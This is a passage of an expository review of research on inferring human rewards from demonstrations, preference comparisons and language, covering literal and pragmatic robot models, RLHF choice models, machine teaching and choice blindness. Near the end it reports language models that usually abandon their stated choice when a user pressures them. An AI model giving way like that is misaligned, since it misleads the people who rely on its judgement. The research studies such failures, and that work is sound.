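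The ranking also depends on the human's teaching being helpful. In the κ model, a woman may walk across her rug to reassure a robot that was already sure enough to do what she wanted. If the payoff is the total reward, her detour lowers it, so it isn't an improving response. Someone who misjudges what the robot will infer may also teach it less than she would have by just doing the task. With people like these, the literal robot may do worse than it does with a literal human, and its worst case may no longer be the better one.

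This condition helps to explain why a literal reading can be safe here, even though Chan and colleagues found in simulations that treating people as merely noisy could be worse than ignoring them. Biases such as short-sightedness can mislead the robot. A competent teacher also departs from the literal model, but in a way that makes the robot's conclusions more accurate.

A robot can allow for both kinds of people. Suppose it assumes that half of people are pedagogic and half are literal. It then expects someone to take the pavement with probability 0.275 when grass is allowed, and seeing someone there raises its belief that grass is forbidden to 0.78. Its average loss is 0.16 with a pedagogic human and 0.50 with a literal one. It does almost as well as the literal robot with literal people, and it gets about half of the pragmatic robot's advantage with pedagogic people. It beats the literal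 robot on average if more than about 28% of people are pedagogic. In the grass example, this mixed robot looks like a better choice than either pure robot for a designer who is unsure whether people are pedagogic or literal.

### The test on people's demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the robots on human demonstrations from the Do and Show groups in Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. Each robot started by assigning equal probability to the eight possible reward functions. It updated these probabilities after every step of a demonstration and finally guessed the most probable reward function. A random guess would be right one time in eight.

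The literal robot assumed the Boltzmann model, and the pragmatic robot assumed the κ model. Milli and Dragan took the parameters from a 2018 paper by Ho and colleagues, who had chosen them as the best qualitative match to these demonstrations. The pragmatic robot therefore used a reasonable model of teaching, already adjusted to the same experiment.

The pragmatic robot did worst with people who were only doing the task. It was significantly less accurate with them than the literal robot was with people who were showing the task, as the theorem predicts. But the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pragmatic robot with people who were showing the task, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

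This difference between the robots was not statistically significant. About thirty teachers gave eight demonstrations each, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for either robot. It is much better evidence against the large advantage that the pragmatic robot's designers would have expected. If the two robots are about equally accurate with teachers and the literal robot is more accurate with everybody else, there is no reason to choose the pragmatic one. Milli and Dragan conclude from the order of the results that the robot should be literal whichever kind of human it faces.

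They then replaced the real people with simulated ones who followed the two models exactly, and the results matched the ranking that the theory predicts. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022), a doctoral thesis that presents the same study, plots these results. With simulated pedagogic people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy appears to be close to 100%, compared with roughly 80% for the literal robot. The pragmatic robot had no lead when the teachers were real people. With simulated literal people, its accuracy falls to about 65%, while the literal robot's stays about the same. Based on these approximate figures from the simulations, the pragmatic robot would be the better choice if more than about 43% of people were pedagogic.

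Reading the same demonstrations pragmatically worked better for Ho and colleagues' human observers than for the robots. It made the observers slightly more accurate and did no detectable harm when the demonstrator was only doing the task. The comparison is loose, because the observers judged the colours one at a time and did not have to name a whole reward function. Still, it suggests that the problem may lie more in this particular model of teaching than in the general idea of reading people pragmatically.

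### People who teach only some of the time

Milli and Dragan's explanation is that people in the teaching group were sometimes literal. The theorem suggests that this would affect the pragmatic robot more than the literal one, because the literal robot's results with the two kinds of people lie between the pragmatic robot's best and worst.

They first tested the idea by treating each person as wholly pedagogic or wholly literal. The literal model fit better for 26 of the 29 people who were only doing the task (89.7%), but the pedagogic model fit better for just 21 of the 30 who were teaching (70.0%). With only 30 teachers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

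Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% of people followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. We would expect this fall, because the pragmatic robot is nearly 100% accurate with pedagogic people and about 65% accurate with literal people, which averages to about 90% for this group.

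Their other version lets the same person switch between teaching and simply doing the task. At each step, she acts pedagogically with probability q and literally with probability 1 − q:

P(a | s, r) = q · P_pedagogic(a | s, r) + (1 − q) · P_literal(a | s, r)

The best-fitting single value of q for the whole teaching group was 0.5. More surprisingly, q = 0.01 fitted far better than a purely literal model, and q = 0.99 fitted far better than a purely pedagogic one.

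Mixing the two models probably improves the score so much because the score multiplies the probabilities of all the steps. If a pure model gives one step a probability of one in a million, that step ruins its score for the whole demonstration. Adding 1% of the other model raises the step's probability to at least a hundredth of what the other model gives it, and lowers the probability of ordinary steps by no more than about 1%. The large improvement therefore shows that real people do things that are almost impossible under each pure model. It is weaker evidence that they switch between teaching and not teaching, because mixing in many other models would also have reduced the penalty for these steps.

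If everybody had q = 0.5, the pragmatic robot would be right 97% of the time in simulation. But the best value of q differed greatly between people and fell loosely into two clusters. When Milli and Dragan simulated people with these individual values, the robot's accuracy dropped back to 90%. A varied group is harder for the robot because people with q near zero give it hardly any hints. People with higher q don't make up for this, because someone who acts pedagogically half the time already gives plenty of hints and raising q further adds little.

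This does not explain the whole result. At 90%, the pragmatic robot would still be ahead of the literal robot, which gets roughly 80% in the simulations. Milli and Dragan acknowledge this, and argue that real people must depart from the pedagogic model in other, unknown ways, and that the literal robot performs better when they do. They consider this a stronger reason to choose the literal robot than its tolerance of people who teach only some of the time.

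At least one of the departures is fairly easy to explain. The pragmatic robot used the same κ for everybody, but Ho and colleagues' later fits to the same experiment found that κ varied between teachers by more than its average. A teacher with a low κ may leave a safe colour unvisited because the detour isn't worth it to her. A robot set to a higher κ would treat this as evidence that the colour is dangerous. Other teachers may have had a different idea of what a watcher finds clear, like the people who zigzagged towards a goal in Ho and colleagues' other experiment. Milli and Dragan did not test a robot that fitted κ to each person, so their result counts against one reasonable pragmatic robot but doesn't show how a more flexible one would do.

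They also tried to fix the pragmatic robot by having it assume the step-by-step mixture, which fitted people much better. The robot was no more accurate, because a model that predicts behaviour better does not always infer rewards better. This makes the half-and-half robot's success on the grass less encouraging. In that example, the robot knew exactly how each kind of person behaves and was unsure only which kind it was watching, whereas on the tiles both of the models it mixed were wrong.

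### Reading too much into other choices

Milli's thesis contains a similar comparison for another kind of hint. A simulated robot is crossing a grid that contains lava, and a person can either correct its path or switch it off. The robot can learn from her intervention alone, or it can also consider why she chose it over the alternatives. If every correction she could make would still take the robot through lava, she will probably switch it off. A robot that considers her other options can then be more confident that lava is bad.

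To do this, the robot must assume how carefully the person chooses between the two kinds of intervention. Milli gives this choice its own rationality parameter, which is 0 if the person chooses at random. Milli simulated people with several values of this parameter and robots that assumed values from 0 to 10, and averaged the results over 50 random reward functions.

When the robots assumed that a person had chosen carefully but she had picked at random, their beliefs were far from correct and they lost more reward. When the person chose with at least moderate care, a wrong value for the parameter changed the robots' beliefs very little. So here, too, it was riskier to assume a message where there was none than to misjudge the strength of a real message.

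Milli's advice in this case is more conditional than the advice to read demonstrations literally. The robot can use a person's choice between kinds of feedback as extra information if people choose well, but if the designer finds that they choose poorly, it is safer not to assume that the choice is informative. The designer therefore needs some evidence about the people who will use the robot, which the worst-case argument does not depend on.

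### Does a pragmatic robot leave people more control?

In their 2026 reply, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac shift the argument from accuracy to control. They argue that a pragmatic robot gives a person more influence over the outcome because it responds more to what she does. They add that literal robots have a known overconfidence problem of their own.

We can check this with their block game, in which the wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side and the L needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the person wanting the wide shape, and that people do want it that often. Suppose also that both players are close to perfectly rational.

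The starting belief is so low that the literal robot completes an L whatever she does. This earns 2 points when she wants the L and 0 when she wants the wide shape, so the average is 0.8 · 2 = 1.6 points with either kind of human.

The pragmatic robot and a pedagogic human share a code, in which the side means the wide shape and the top means the L, so they always score 2. A literal human who wants the wide shape puts her block at the side and also scores 2. But if she wants the L, she has no preference between the two positions. Half the time she puts her block at the side, gets the wide shape and scores 0, so her average for the L is 1 point. Over both goals she averages

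0.2 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 1.2

| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are right about pedagogic people, and Milli and Dragan about literal ones. The pragmatic robot does better on average if more than half of people are pedagogic.

That threshold depends on how common the wide shape is. If people want it with probability b, and the robot knows this, the pragmatic robot wins when the share of pedagogic people is above

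(1 − 3b) / (1 − b)

This is 78% when b is 0.1, 50% when b is 0.2, and 14% when b is 0.3. Once b is above one third, the literal robot no longer requires the L, and the two robots make the same moves. When the wide shape is rarer, giving people a way to ask for it helps less, and a literal human will ask for it by accident more often.

The claim about control is correct in this game, but little of that control comes from the robot's insight into people. The pragmatic robot puts its block at the side whatever she does, so her block decides the shape. If she puts it at the side, the shape is wide, and if she puts it on top, the shape is an L. A robot with no model of people, built to put its last block at the side, would give her as much control and score the same points. The literal robot changes its move in response to hers, which cancels the effect of her choice.

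Control helps only people who use it. When a literal human who wants an L puts her block at the side, the pragmatic robot, which had been 80% sure that she wanted an L, becomes certain that she wants the wide shape. This is the overconfidence that Milli and Dragan warn about. However, she can learn from the mistake and put her block on top next time, and from then on she will get an L whenever she wants one. Someone who wants the wide shape from the literal robot can't fix the problem this way, as long as the robot starts each game with the same belief.

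The literal robot's better worst case also depends on averaging over goals. When a person wants the wide shape, the literal robot scores 0 every time. The pragmatic robot's lowest average for any combination of person and goal is 1, for a literal human who wants the L. A designer who wants to make sure nobody does very badly would therefore choose the pragmatic robot in this game, even if everybody were literal.

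So far the robot's starting belief has been accurate. Suppose instead that half of people want the wide shape, but the robot still starts by giving this a probability of 0.2. The literal robot now averages 1 point. The pragmatic robot does better with both kinds of people, averaging 2 with pedagogic people and 1.5 with literal people. The same is true whenever more than a third of people want the wide shape and the robot's starting probability is below one third. This doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's theorem, because the literal robot is a best response to the literal human only if its starting belief matches how common each goal is. A new household robot may well start with poor guesses about what its owner wants, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's argument for control is strongest in that case.

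## The view that people should be helped to fit the learner's model

Literal and pragmatic robots both learn from people as they already behave. Milli and Dragan also suggest that simpler robots may be easier to teach, so a designer could keep the robot simple and help people teach it. Their ranking gives a reason to try this, because a literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic human as with a literal human.

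Helping people could also solve a problem that the theory of shared goals leaves open, which is how a person and a robot come to interpret an action the same way. A person can't work out from the equations whether the red button fetches the red object, but she can learn it from a label on the button. Similarly, a robot has less need to guess whether someone is teaching it if its maker has told that person how it will interpret her actions.

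### Two models of what a preference means

The most direct test of this approach uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers also use to train chatbots, people choose between two pieces of behaviour, and the learner infers a reward function from their choices by assuming a model of how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the assumed model.

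The most common assumption is the partial-return model, in which people favour whichever segment of behaviour collects more reward while they watch:

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic( Σ r in σ₁ − Σ r in σ₂ )

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two segments, and logistic(x) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options. The regret model instead supposes that people judge how far each segment departs from the best possible decisions:

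regret(σ) = Σ [ V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) ]

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic( regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁) )

Q\*(s, a) is the action's Q-value, and V\*(s) is the highest Q-value available in state s. The difference is what the action gave away.

A van is eight moves from a destination worth 50 points. Each move costs 1 point, and the van can pick up each coin once for 1 point. On the first path, it drives three moves towards the destination, for a partial return of −3. On the second, it drives three moves the other way and picks up two coins, for a partial return of −1. The partial-return model predicts that people will choose the second path 88% of the time. But the van can still get the best possible score of 42 after the first path, and at most 38 after the second, so the paths' regrets are 0 and 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first path 98% of the time. If a learner assumes the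 partial-return model and people keep choosing the first path, it may wrongly infer that they dislike coins.

### Showing, training and rewording

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a similar driving game. They hid its rewards from the learning algorithm but taught them to every participant, so that the researchers could check people's choices against each model. They then tested three interventions, each against a control group.

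In the first experiment, people saw each path's partial return or regret beside it, but nobody told them to use these figures. A designer could not show these figures in practice, because calculating them requires the reward function that the learner is meant to infer.

In the second, the researchers trained people to calculate one of the two quantities and had them practise on 18 pairs of paths, with feedback on 12. They then asked which of two new paths had the higher "score so far" or the higher "biggest possible final score". The biggest possible final score ranks paths the same way regret does when both paths start in the same place and nothing depends on chance. In a follow-up, people trained on the driving game and then judged paths in a space game with different rewards.

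The third intervention changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?".

The table shows how often people chose the path that the target model ranks higher. In the last column, "better" means that the learnt reward function led to near-optimal driving more often than the one learnt from the control group.

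| Intervention | Target model | People (helped / control) | Control | Helped | Learnt reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Showing | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
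| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

Showing people the figures and training them in the same game brought their choices significantly closer to either model. Training them before they moved to a new game and rewording the question did so only for partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Those people did find it harder to focus than the partial-return group, but they rated the difficulty only 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"), which is weak evidence of exhaustion. The researchers also mention a simpler explanation, that people already choose largely by regret, so training had less to add.

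The one worse result shows that people can fit the learner's model and still teach it badly if they are given the wrong pairs to compare. If two paths have the same number of moves, adding a point to every move raises both partial returns equally and leaves the choice between them unchanged. Such comparisons therefore don't show whether the reward for driving around is slightly negative or slightly positive, and if it is positive, the best plan is never to arrive. Comparisons in which one path reaches the end early can distinguish the two cases, but the randomly generated pairs included few of them. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the learnt reward.

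Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested reworded questions in a version of the task with tunnels that send the van to a random place. A good decision can have a bad result in this version, so they added a third model, change in expected return, which counts the reward collected plus the change in V\* between the start and the end of the path. They asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer people towards this model. The question had no significant effect in that direction, but it moved people significantly towards the regret model. A designer who rewords a question would therefore have to test its effect.

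These experiments are small. Each person made about 50 comparisons, and the significance tests treat these as separate observations, so a few unusual people could have had a large influence on the results. The researchers also discarded data from 19 of the 49 people in the training experiment and 33 of the 60 in the rewording experiment for failing checks on comprehension or attention. The interventions worked on people who had already understood the game, but a household robot would have to learn from its owner even if the owner was confused or inattentive.

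### Letting an algorithm choose the lesson

Researchers in machine teaching ask how well a learner could do with an ideal teacher, an algorithm that knows the true reward function and picks the smallest set of examples that will lead the learner to it. Suppose a robot needs to know how many extra steps its owner would walk to avoid her rug, and the answer is 3.5. The teacher can show that she prefers a detour of three steps to crossing the rug, and prefers crossing it to a detour of four. These two examples narrow the answer to between three and four. A learner that started with a range of 0 to 16 and chose its own questions, halving the range each time, would need four questions to narrow it that far.

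Brown and Niekum applied this idea to IRL in 2019, with demonstrations in a single environment. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, extend it to several environments and to comparisons, corrections and emergency stops as well. They assume that reward is a weighted sum of features, such as steps taken and rugs crossed. If the person never makes mistakes, every piece of feedback then becomes one or more constraints on the weights w:

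w · [ Φ(preferred) − Φ(rejected) ] ≥ 0

Φ is the sum of the features along a trajectory, with later features discounted. The teacher tries to shrink the region of weights that satisfy every constraint.

With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations shrink the region most, because each one shows that the chosen action is at least as good as every alternative at every step. Larian and colleagues prove that with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a smaller region than demonstrations, corrections or stops, except in some degenerate cases. A demonstration doesn't show which of two bad trajectories is worse, a correction compares only trajectories that start in the same place, and a stop compares a trajectory only with a halted version of itself.

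They also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave an ambiguity that feedback in another environment would remove. For example, in a room where the only way round the rug takes two extra steps, the robot can learn whether avoiding the rug is worth two steps to its owner, but not whether it is worth five.

Larian and colleagues' teaching algorithm lists every constraint that any feedback in any training environment could produce. It then repeatedly picks the environment that covers the most remaining constraints until the list is covered, and chooses feedback within those environments in the same way. They tested it in two simulated domains, each with 50 layouts, 10 of which they held out for testing. With the feedback the algorithm chose, the learner lost no reward on the held-out layouts in one domain and almost none in the other. The same amount of randomly chosen feedback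 covered only a small fraction of the constraints, and the learner behaved clearly worse. When feedback was random in the domain with lava, the learner learned more from emergency stops than from comparisons, although comparisons are stronger in theory. This was because the stops tended to come just before the robot entered the lava, while two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it.

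Larian and colleagues' study involved no people, and they leave noisy human feedback for later work. An algorithm doesn't know a real person's reward function, so it can't choose her answers, but it may be able to choose the environment where she gives them. The trajectories possible in an environment partly determine what it can reveal about her reward function. For example, a robot could ask its owner to demonstrate in the hall as well as the kitchen without knowing what she wants in either.

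### Telling the teacher what the robot already knows

A human teacher also needs to know what the robot has yet to learn. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, consider a robot that several members of a family teach to set the table. On Monday one shows it where the cutlery goes, and on Thursday another corrects the position of the mug. When the first returns, he teaches it where the mug goes, because he doesn't know the robot has already learnt this.

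In Mirenzi and Admoni's setup, the teacher makes each comparison by building two arrangements and marking the better one. They measure what the robot learns in bits, where ruling out half of the remaining possibilities is one bit and ruling out three quarters is two. A robot that chooses its own questions can't gain more than one bit per answer on average, but a teacher who knows the answer can choose a comparison that gives more. He loses some of this advantage when his idea of the robot's knowledge is out of date. If he thinks four times as many possibilities remain as really do, his estimate is two bits behind.

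The robot can show the teacher what it has learnt with an "understanding statement", which is itself a comparison, such as two arrangements that show it has learnt to put the cup on the right of the plate. The simpler version reports the robot's average belief. The tailored version uses second-order theory of mind, meaning that the robot reasons about what the teacher thinks it knows, which it tracks by recording the lessons he has given and the statements he has received. From the statements that are true of its own beliefs, it picks the one that should do most to correct his view of what it knows.

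Mirenzi and Admoni simulated four teachers who took turns and did not see one another's lessons. The number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to the number of weights in the reward function. At the rates they found, learning 20 weights would take about 32 rounds if the robot asks its own questions, 16 if the teachers always know what the robot knows, 22 if they get no statements, and 19 if they get tailored statements. Reports of the average belief helped with 10 weights, but with 20 or more they were no better than giving no statements.

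In one study, 101 people each taught a simulated robot to place a fork, a knife and a cup, taking turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. Tailored statements improved the robot's final accuracy compared with no statements (d = 0.30) and with average-belief statements (d = 0.24). Both effects are small. If the differences follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.30 means about 62% of people did better with tailored statements than with none. Because final accuracy also includes what the simulated teacher taught, Mirenzi and Admoni separately measured the improvement during people's own turns. By that measure, tailored statements still helped more than no statements (d = 0.24) but had no significant advantage over average-belief statements (d = 0.07).

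There is some evidence that people teach better when a robot tells them what it has learned, but little evidence that it needs to model their beliefs to get this benefit. Tailoring what the robot says to those beliefs also gives up the simplicity that made this approach attractive, and it assumes that the teacher takes in each statement exactly as the robot would.

### What people read into a design

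People may also pick up how to use a system from its layout. Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues studied this in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026), using a game in which 60 people acted as designers and 50 as users. A designer placed identical-looking keys on trays in a room with locked doors. The user wanted the fruit behind the doors and had to guess from each key's position which door it opened.

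The pragmatic designer model scores a placement lower the further the user has to walk and the larger the error in a literal user's belief about the keys. Together, the weights on these two terms serve the same purpose as κ, because they set how much extra walking the designer accepts for a clearer message. The model's predictions correlated with people's placements at .95, compared with .32 for a model that minimised only the walk. In one room, the most convenient tray was equally far from both doors, and a slightly less convenient one pointed to the right door. People divided their choices between the two trays.

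Ying and colleagues told users that another person had arranged the room to help them, and the users reasoned about this designer in turn. When a key lay midway between two doors, they tended to infer that it opened door 2, because a helpful designer would have put a key for door 1 in a tray on the left. A pragmatic model matched their ratings slightly better than one based on distance alone (.95 against .91).

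This suggests that people treat a layout as a message from whoever made it, though it isn't direct evidence about robots that learn preferences, because the user here is working out how something functions, not what somebody wants. The same tendency may be part of how rewording works, since someone asked about "decision-making" can infer that the questioner isn't interested in the immediate score. It also means people can find hints in a feedback form that its designer never intended.

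### Whether the help changes what people want

Training people to answer in a certain way may change the preferences that the learner is supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change how people turn their reward function into answers without changing the reward function itself. They also consider whether the interventions merely taught people the game's rewards. If so, they argue, the group that learnt the most should have fitted both models best, but no group did in the three main experiments.

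But the participants were working with rewards the researchers had given them, so the experiments can't show what happens to people's own preferences. Somebody who spends an hour learning to judge a care robot by its immediate results might start to care more about those results. There are also signs that people don't always endorse what they learn to say. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), people trained in the same game to judge by regret rated their agreement with that rule at 6.3, while those trained to judge by partial return rated theirs at only 4.2. The partial-return group gave more consistent answers, but they were applying a rule they often disagreed with.

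Another reply is that no question is neutral. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare collecting feedback to designing a survey, and cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed that a machine would learn from them. Some overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have. "Which path do you prefer?" therefore also influences people, in a way that the learner doesn't account for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that a designer could ask more than one kind of question. Answers about partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and answers about regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learner can use both if it knows which question each answer belongs to.

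### People who don't check their own answers

This approach also relies on people to notice when their answers don't reflect what they meant. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people read pairs of chatbot responses and chose the better one. On one trial in five, the next page showed them the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four they were shown. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The swapped response wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the person praised it as specific and accurate.

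Psychologists call this choice blindness. The result undermines the hope that people will notice when a system has misrecorded or misread them. It does not show that 91% of people's answers are wrong, because the swap came after an honest choice. The page also showed only one response, with no label to connect it to the earlier pair, so some people may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked. Wu adds that choice blindness can alter preferences, citing earlier studies in which people's later choices of faces and their voting intentions shifted towards the swapped answers. Asking people to explain their choices in order to improve feedback could therefore entrench a mistake.

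The usual checks would not reveal the damage either. When Wu swapped 10% of the labels used to train a reward model, the model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping about 16% of the labels for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the margin by which the model scored preferred responses above rejected ones. With half the labels swapped, choosing the model's highest-scoring response was no better than choosing at random, yet the scores of the chosen responses kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

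Language models are not an obvious replacement for human judges. Wu told fifteen of them, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. But when Wu reported a model's choice correctly and explicitly pressured it to change that choice, the typical model changed it about nine times in ten.

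Wu's suggested remedies also focus on the person: calibrating people's confidence, checking their choices for consistency in tournaments, and having them state their criteria before they choose. The last resembles Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training, since both fix in advance what an answer means. Wu did not test any of these remedies. Stating a criterion first would make a swapped answer easier to spot, but it would not show whether the criterion was the person's own or came from the training.

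## What sets the balance between acting now and informing for later: evidence from language

A woman who tells a travel assistant "Book the 11 a.m. flight" gets the right flight today, but the assistant may not know what to book next month, when nothing leaves at 11. If she says "I hate early starts", two or three of today's flights may still fit, but the remark will help with later bookings. Her choice between an instruction and a description therefore shows how she balances getting the right flight now against informing the assistant for later. Demonstrations rarely separate these two aims so well, because the same step can take a person toward a door and show a robot where the person wants to go.

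The views in the earlier sections differ on what sets this balance. In the κ model, the person values the listener's understanding for its own sake, and κ could be a lasting trait of hers or just a number chosen to make the model fit. In an assistance game, the balance depends on what the robot will do for her later, so she should explain more when she expects to rely on it for longer.

### A speaker who both instructs and describes

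Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, model a traveller who talks to a booking assistant. If her reward function is r and the flights on offer are M, she says u with probability

P(u | r, M) = w · P_action(u | r, M) + (1 − w) · P_reward(u | r)

The action weight w is how much she cares about the listener's present action as against describing her reward function.

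Computing P_action takes two steps. The Boltzmann model first gives the probability that she has each flight in mind. (Lin and colleagues set β to infinity, so she always means the best one.) She then chooses an utterance with probability proportional to how likely it is to make a simple listener book that flight. The simple listener is a neural network trained to match utterances to flights. P_reward comes from a second network, trained to predict what people with given preferences tend to say, regardless of the flights on offer.

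The assistant inverts the model with Bayes' rule and uses the result as its prior for the next booking.

Suppose a traveller choosing between an evening JetBlue flight and a morning Delta flight says "the JetBlue one". Three kinds of traveller are equally likely beforehand: one who cares only about flying JetBlue, one who cares only about leaving in the evening, and one who mainly wants to leave in the morning but also likes JetBlue.

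At w = 1 she is only trying to get the right flight booked. The JetBlue lover and the evening traveller both want the evening flight, and "the evening one" would secure it just as well, so each says "the JetBlue one" half the time. The morning traveller wants the other flight and never says it. At w = 0 she describes her tastes without regard to what is on offer. Say that the JetBlue lover then mentions JetBlue with probability 0.9, the evening traveller with probability 0.1, and the morning traveller with probability 0.3. The assistant's beliefs after hearing "the JetBlue one" are:

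| | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about JetBlue | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Cares only about evenings | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Mornings first, then JetBlue | 0 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

If tomorrow's choice is between a morning JetBlue flight and an evening Delta flight, the assistant's probability that she wants JetBlue will be 50% at w = 1, 74% at w = 0.5 and 92% at w = 0. At w = 1 the assistant learns from which flight she picked out, and at w = 0 from which feature she mentioned.

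### The flight-booking game

Lin and colleagues collected utterances by pairing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One played a traveller with secret weights on eight features of a flight, such as its airline, price and number of stops, and the other played the assistant. Each game had six rounds, with three new flights in each. In the first round, the traveller described the flight she wanted. In later rounds, the assistant could either choose a flight alone or ask her for another description. A correct choice earned 25 points, asking for a description lost 20, and a wrong choice lost 100. Travellers therefore had a reason to explain their tastes early.

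The researchers then gave the utterances to three versions of the model and checked how often the weights each version inferred would identify the best flight in each of 1,000 random sets of three flights. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The model succeeded 52.8% of the time with w = 1, 57.8% with w = 0, and 59.1% with w = 0.5. A model given the exact values of three of the eight weights and no information about the others would succeed 60.2% of the time.

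Both differences from the combined version are statistically significant, but most of the gain over the w = 1 version came from treating words as descriptions. The information from the flights added only 1.3 points. The test used the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the players had understood each other best. Lin and colleagues set w to 0.5 without fitting it, so the result doesn't show that people give the two aims equal weight.

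Words helped most when the assistant had heard only a few utterances, because people tend to mention their strongest preferences first and then repeat themselves. But each new flight they pick out still reveals something about how they weigh one feature against another.

No single w seems to suit every utterance. One traveller wrote "i like the flight that is $64", which identifies a flight but gives little other information. Another expressed a general preference about airlines: "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!" When Lin and colleagues let the model use whichever of w = 1 and w = 0 did better in each round, its accuracy rose to 62.9%. The model needed the right answers to make that choice, so a real assistant would gain less.

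### Counting the decisions still to come

Sumers and colleagues tie the balance to how far ahead the speaker looks. They develop the model in two papers, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) and *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022). A guide who knows which mushrooms are good says one thing to a tourist, who then picks one mushroom from each patch he visits. The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones. Her horizon H is the number of patches she has in mind, including the first, and she favours utterances with a high value of

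U = U_present + (H − 1) · U_future

U_present is the reward the tourist can expect from the visible patch if he takes her words literally, and U_future is what he can expect from an average patch. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, the researchers divide this total by H. The ranking of utterances stays the same, and the present patch gets a share of 1/H, which plays a part similar to w. (The division does matter for a noisy speaker, because without it a longer horizon also makes her choices more consistent.)

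An instruction names a mushroom. The literal tourist takes that mushroom if he finds it in a patch and otherwise picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2". The literal tourist rules out every reward function inconsistent with the description, treats the remaining functions as equally likely, and favours the mushrooms with the highest average reward across them.

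A mushroom's true value is the sum of its colour (green +2, red 0, blue −2) and its texture (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1). Suppose the visible patch holds a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a striped red one worth −1 and a solid blue one worth −2. With the tourist's noise at the level that Sumers and colleagues use, four possible utterances earn him these totals:

| The guide says | This patch | Each later patch | Total, H = 1 | Total, H = 2 | Total, H = 4 |
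|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 2.46 |
| "Spotted is +2" (false) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.63 | 2.90 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.61 | 3.16 |

An instruction to pick a particular mushroom is best if the tourist will visit only one patch, but it helps little later because most patches won't contain that mushroom. "Green is +2" is useless in the current patch, where nothing is green, but it is the best thing to say to a tourist who will visit four or more patches. If the tourist will visit two or three, the guide does best to exaggerate the value of spotted mushrooms, so that the tourist follows her advice more reliably.

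Sumers and colleagues simulated a nearly perfect guide for all 84 possible first patches and for horizons from 1 to 10. Guides with short horizons chose utterances that helped with the visible patch but generalised poorly. Guides with horizons above 2 used only descriptions. They switch this early partly because each patch has only three mushrooms, so a description can often single out the best one. When patches have more mushrooms, instructions stay useful at longer horizons.

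### Inferring the horizon along with the reward

A pragmatic tourist infers which values would have led the guide to say what she said, and the answer depends on how far ahead she was thinking. In the simulations, he generalised too far and did worse than a literal tourist when he assumed that the guide was thinking beyond the visible patch but she was not. This extends Milli and Dragan's warning about pragmatic robots to language.

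If the tourist doesn't know the horizon, he can infer it together with the reward function:

P(r | u, s) ∝ Σ over H of P(u | r, s, H) · P(H) · P(r)

An instruction suggests a short horizon, so the listener draws only modest conclusions from it about patches other than the visible one. A description suggests a longer horizon, so he generalises more. In the simulations, inferring the horizon this way made his conclusions more cautious but removed the harm from assuming the wrong horizon.

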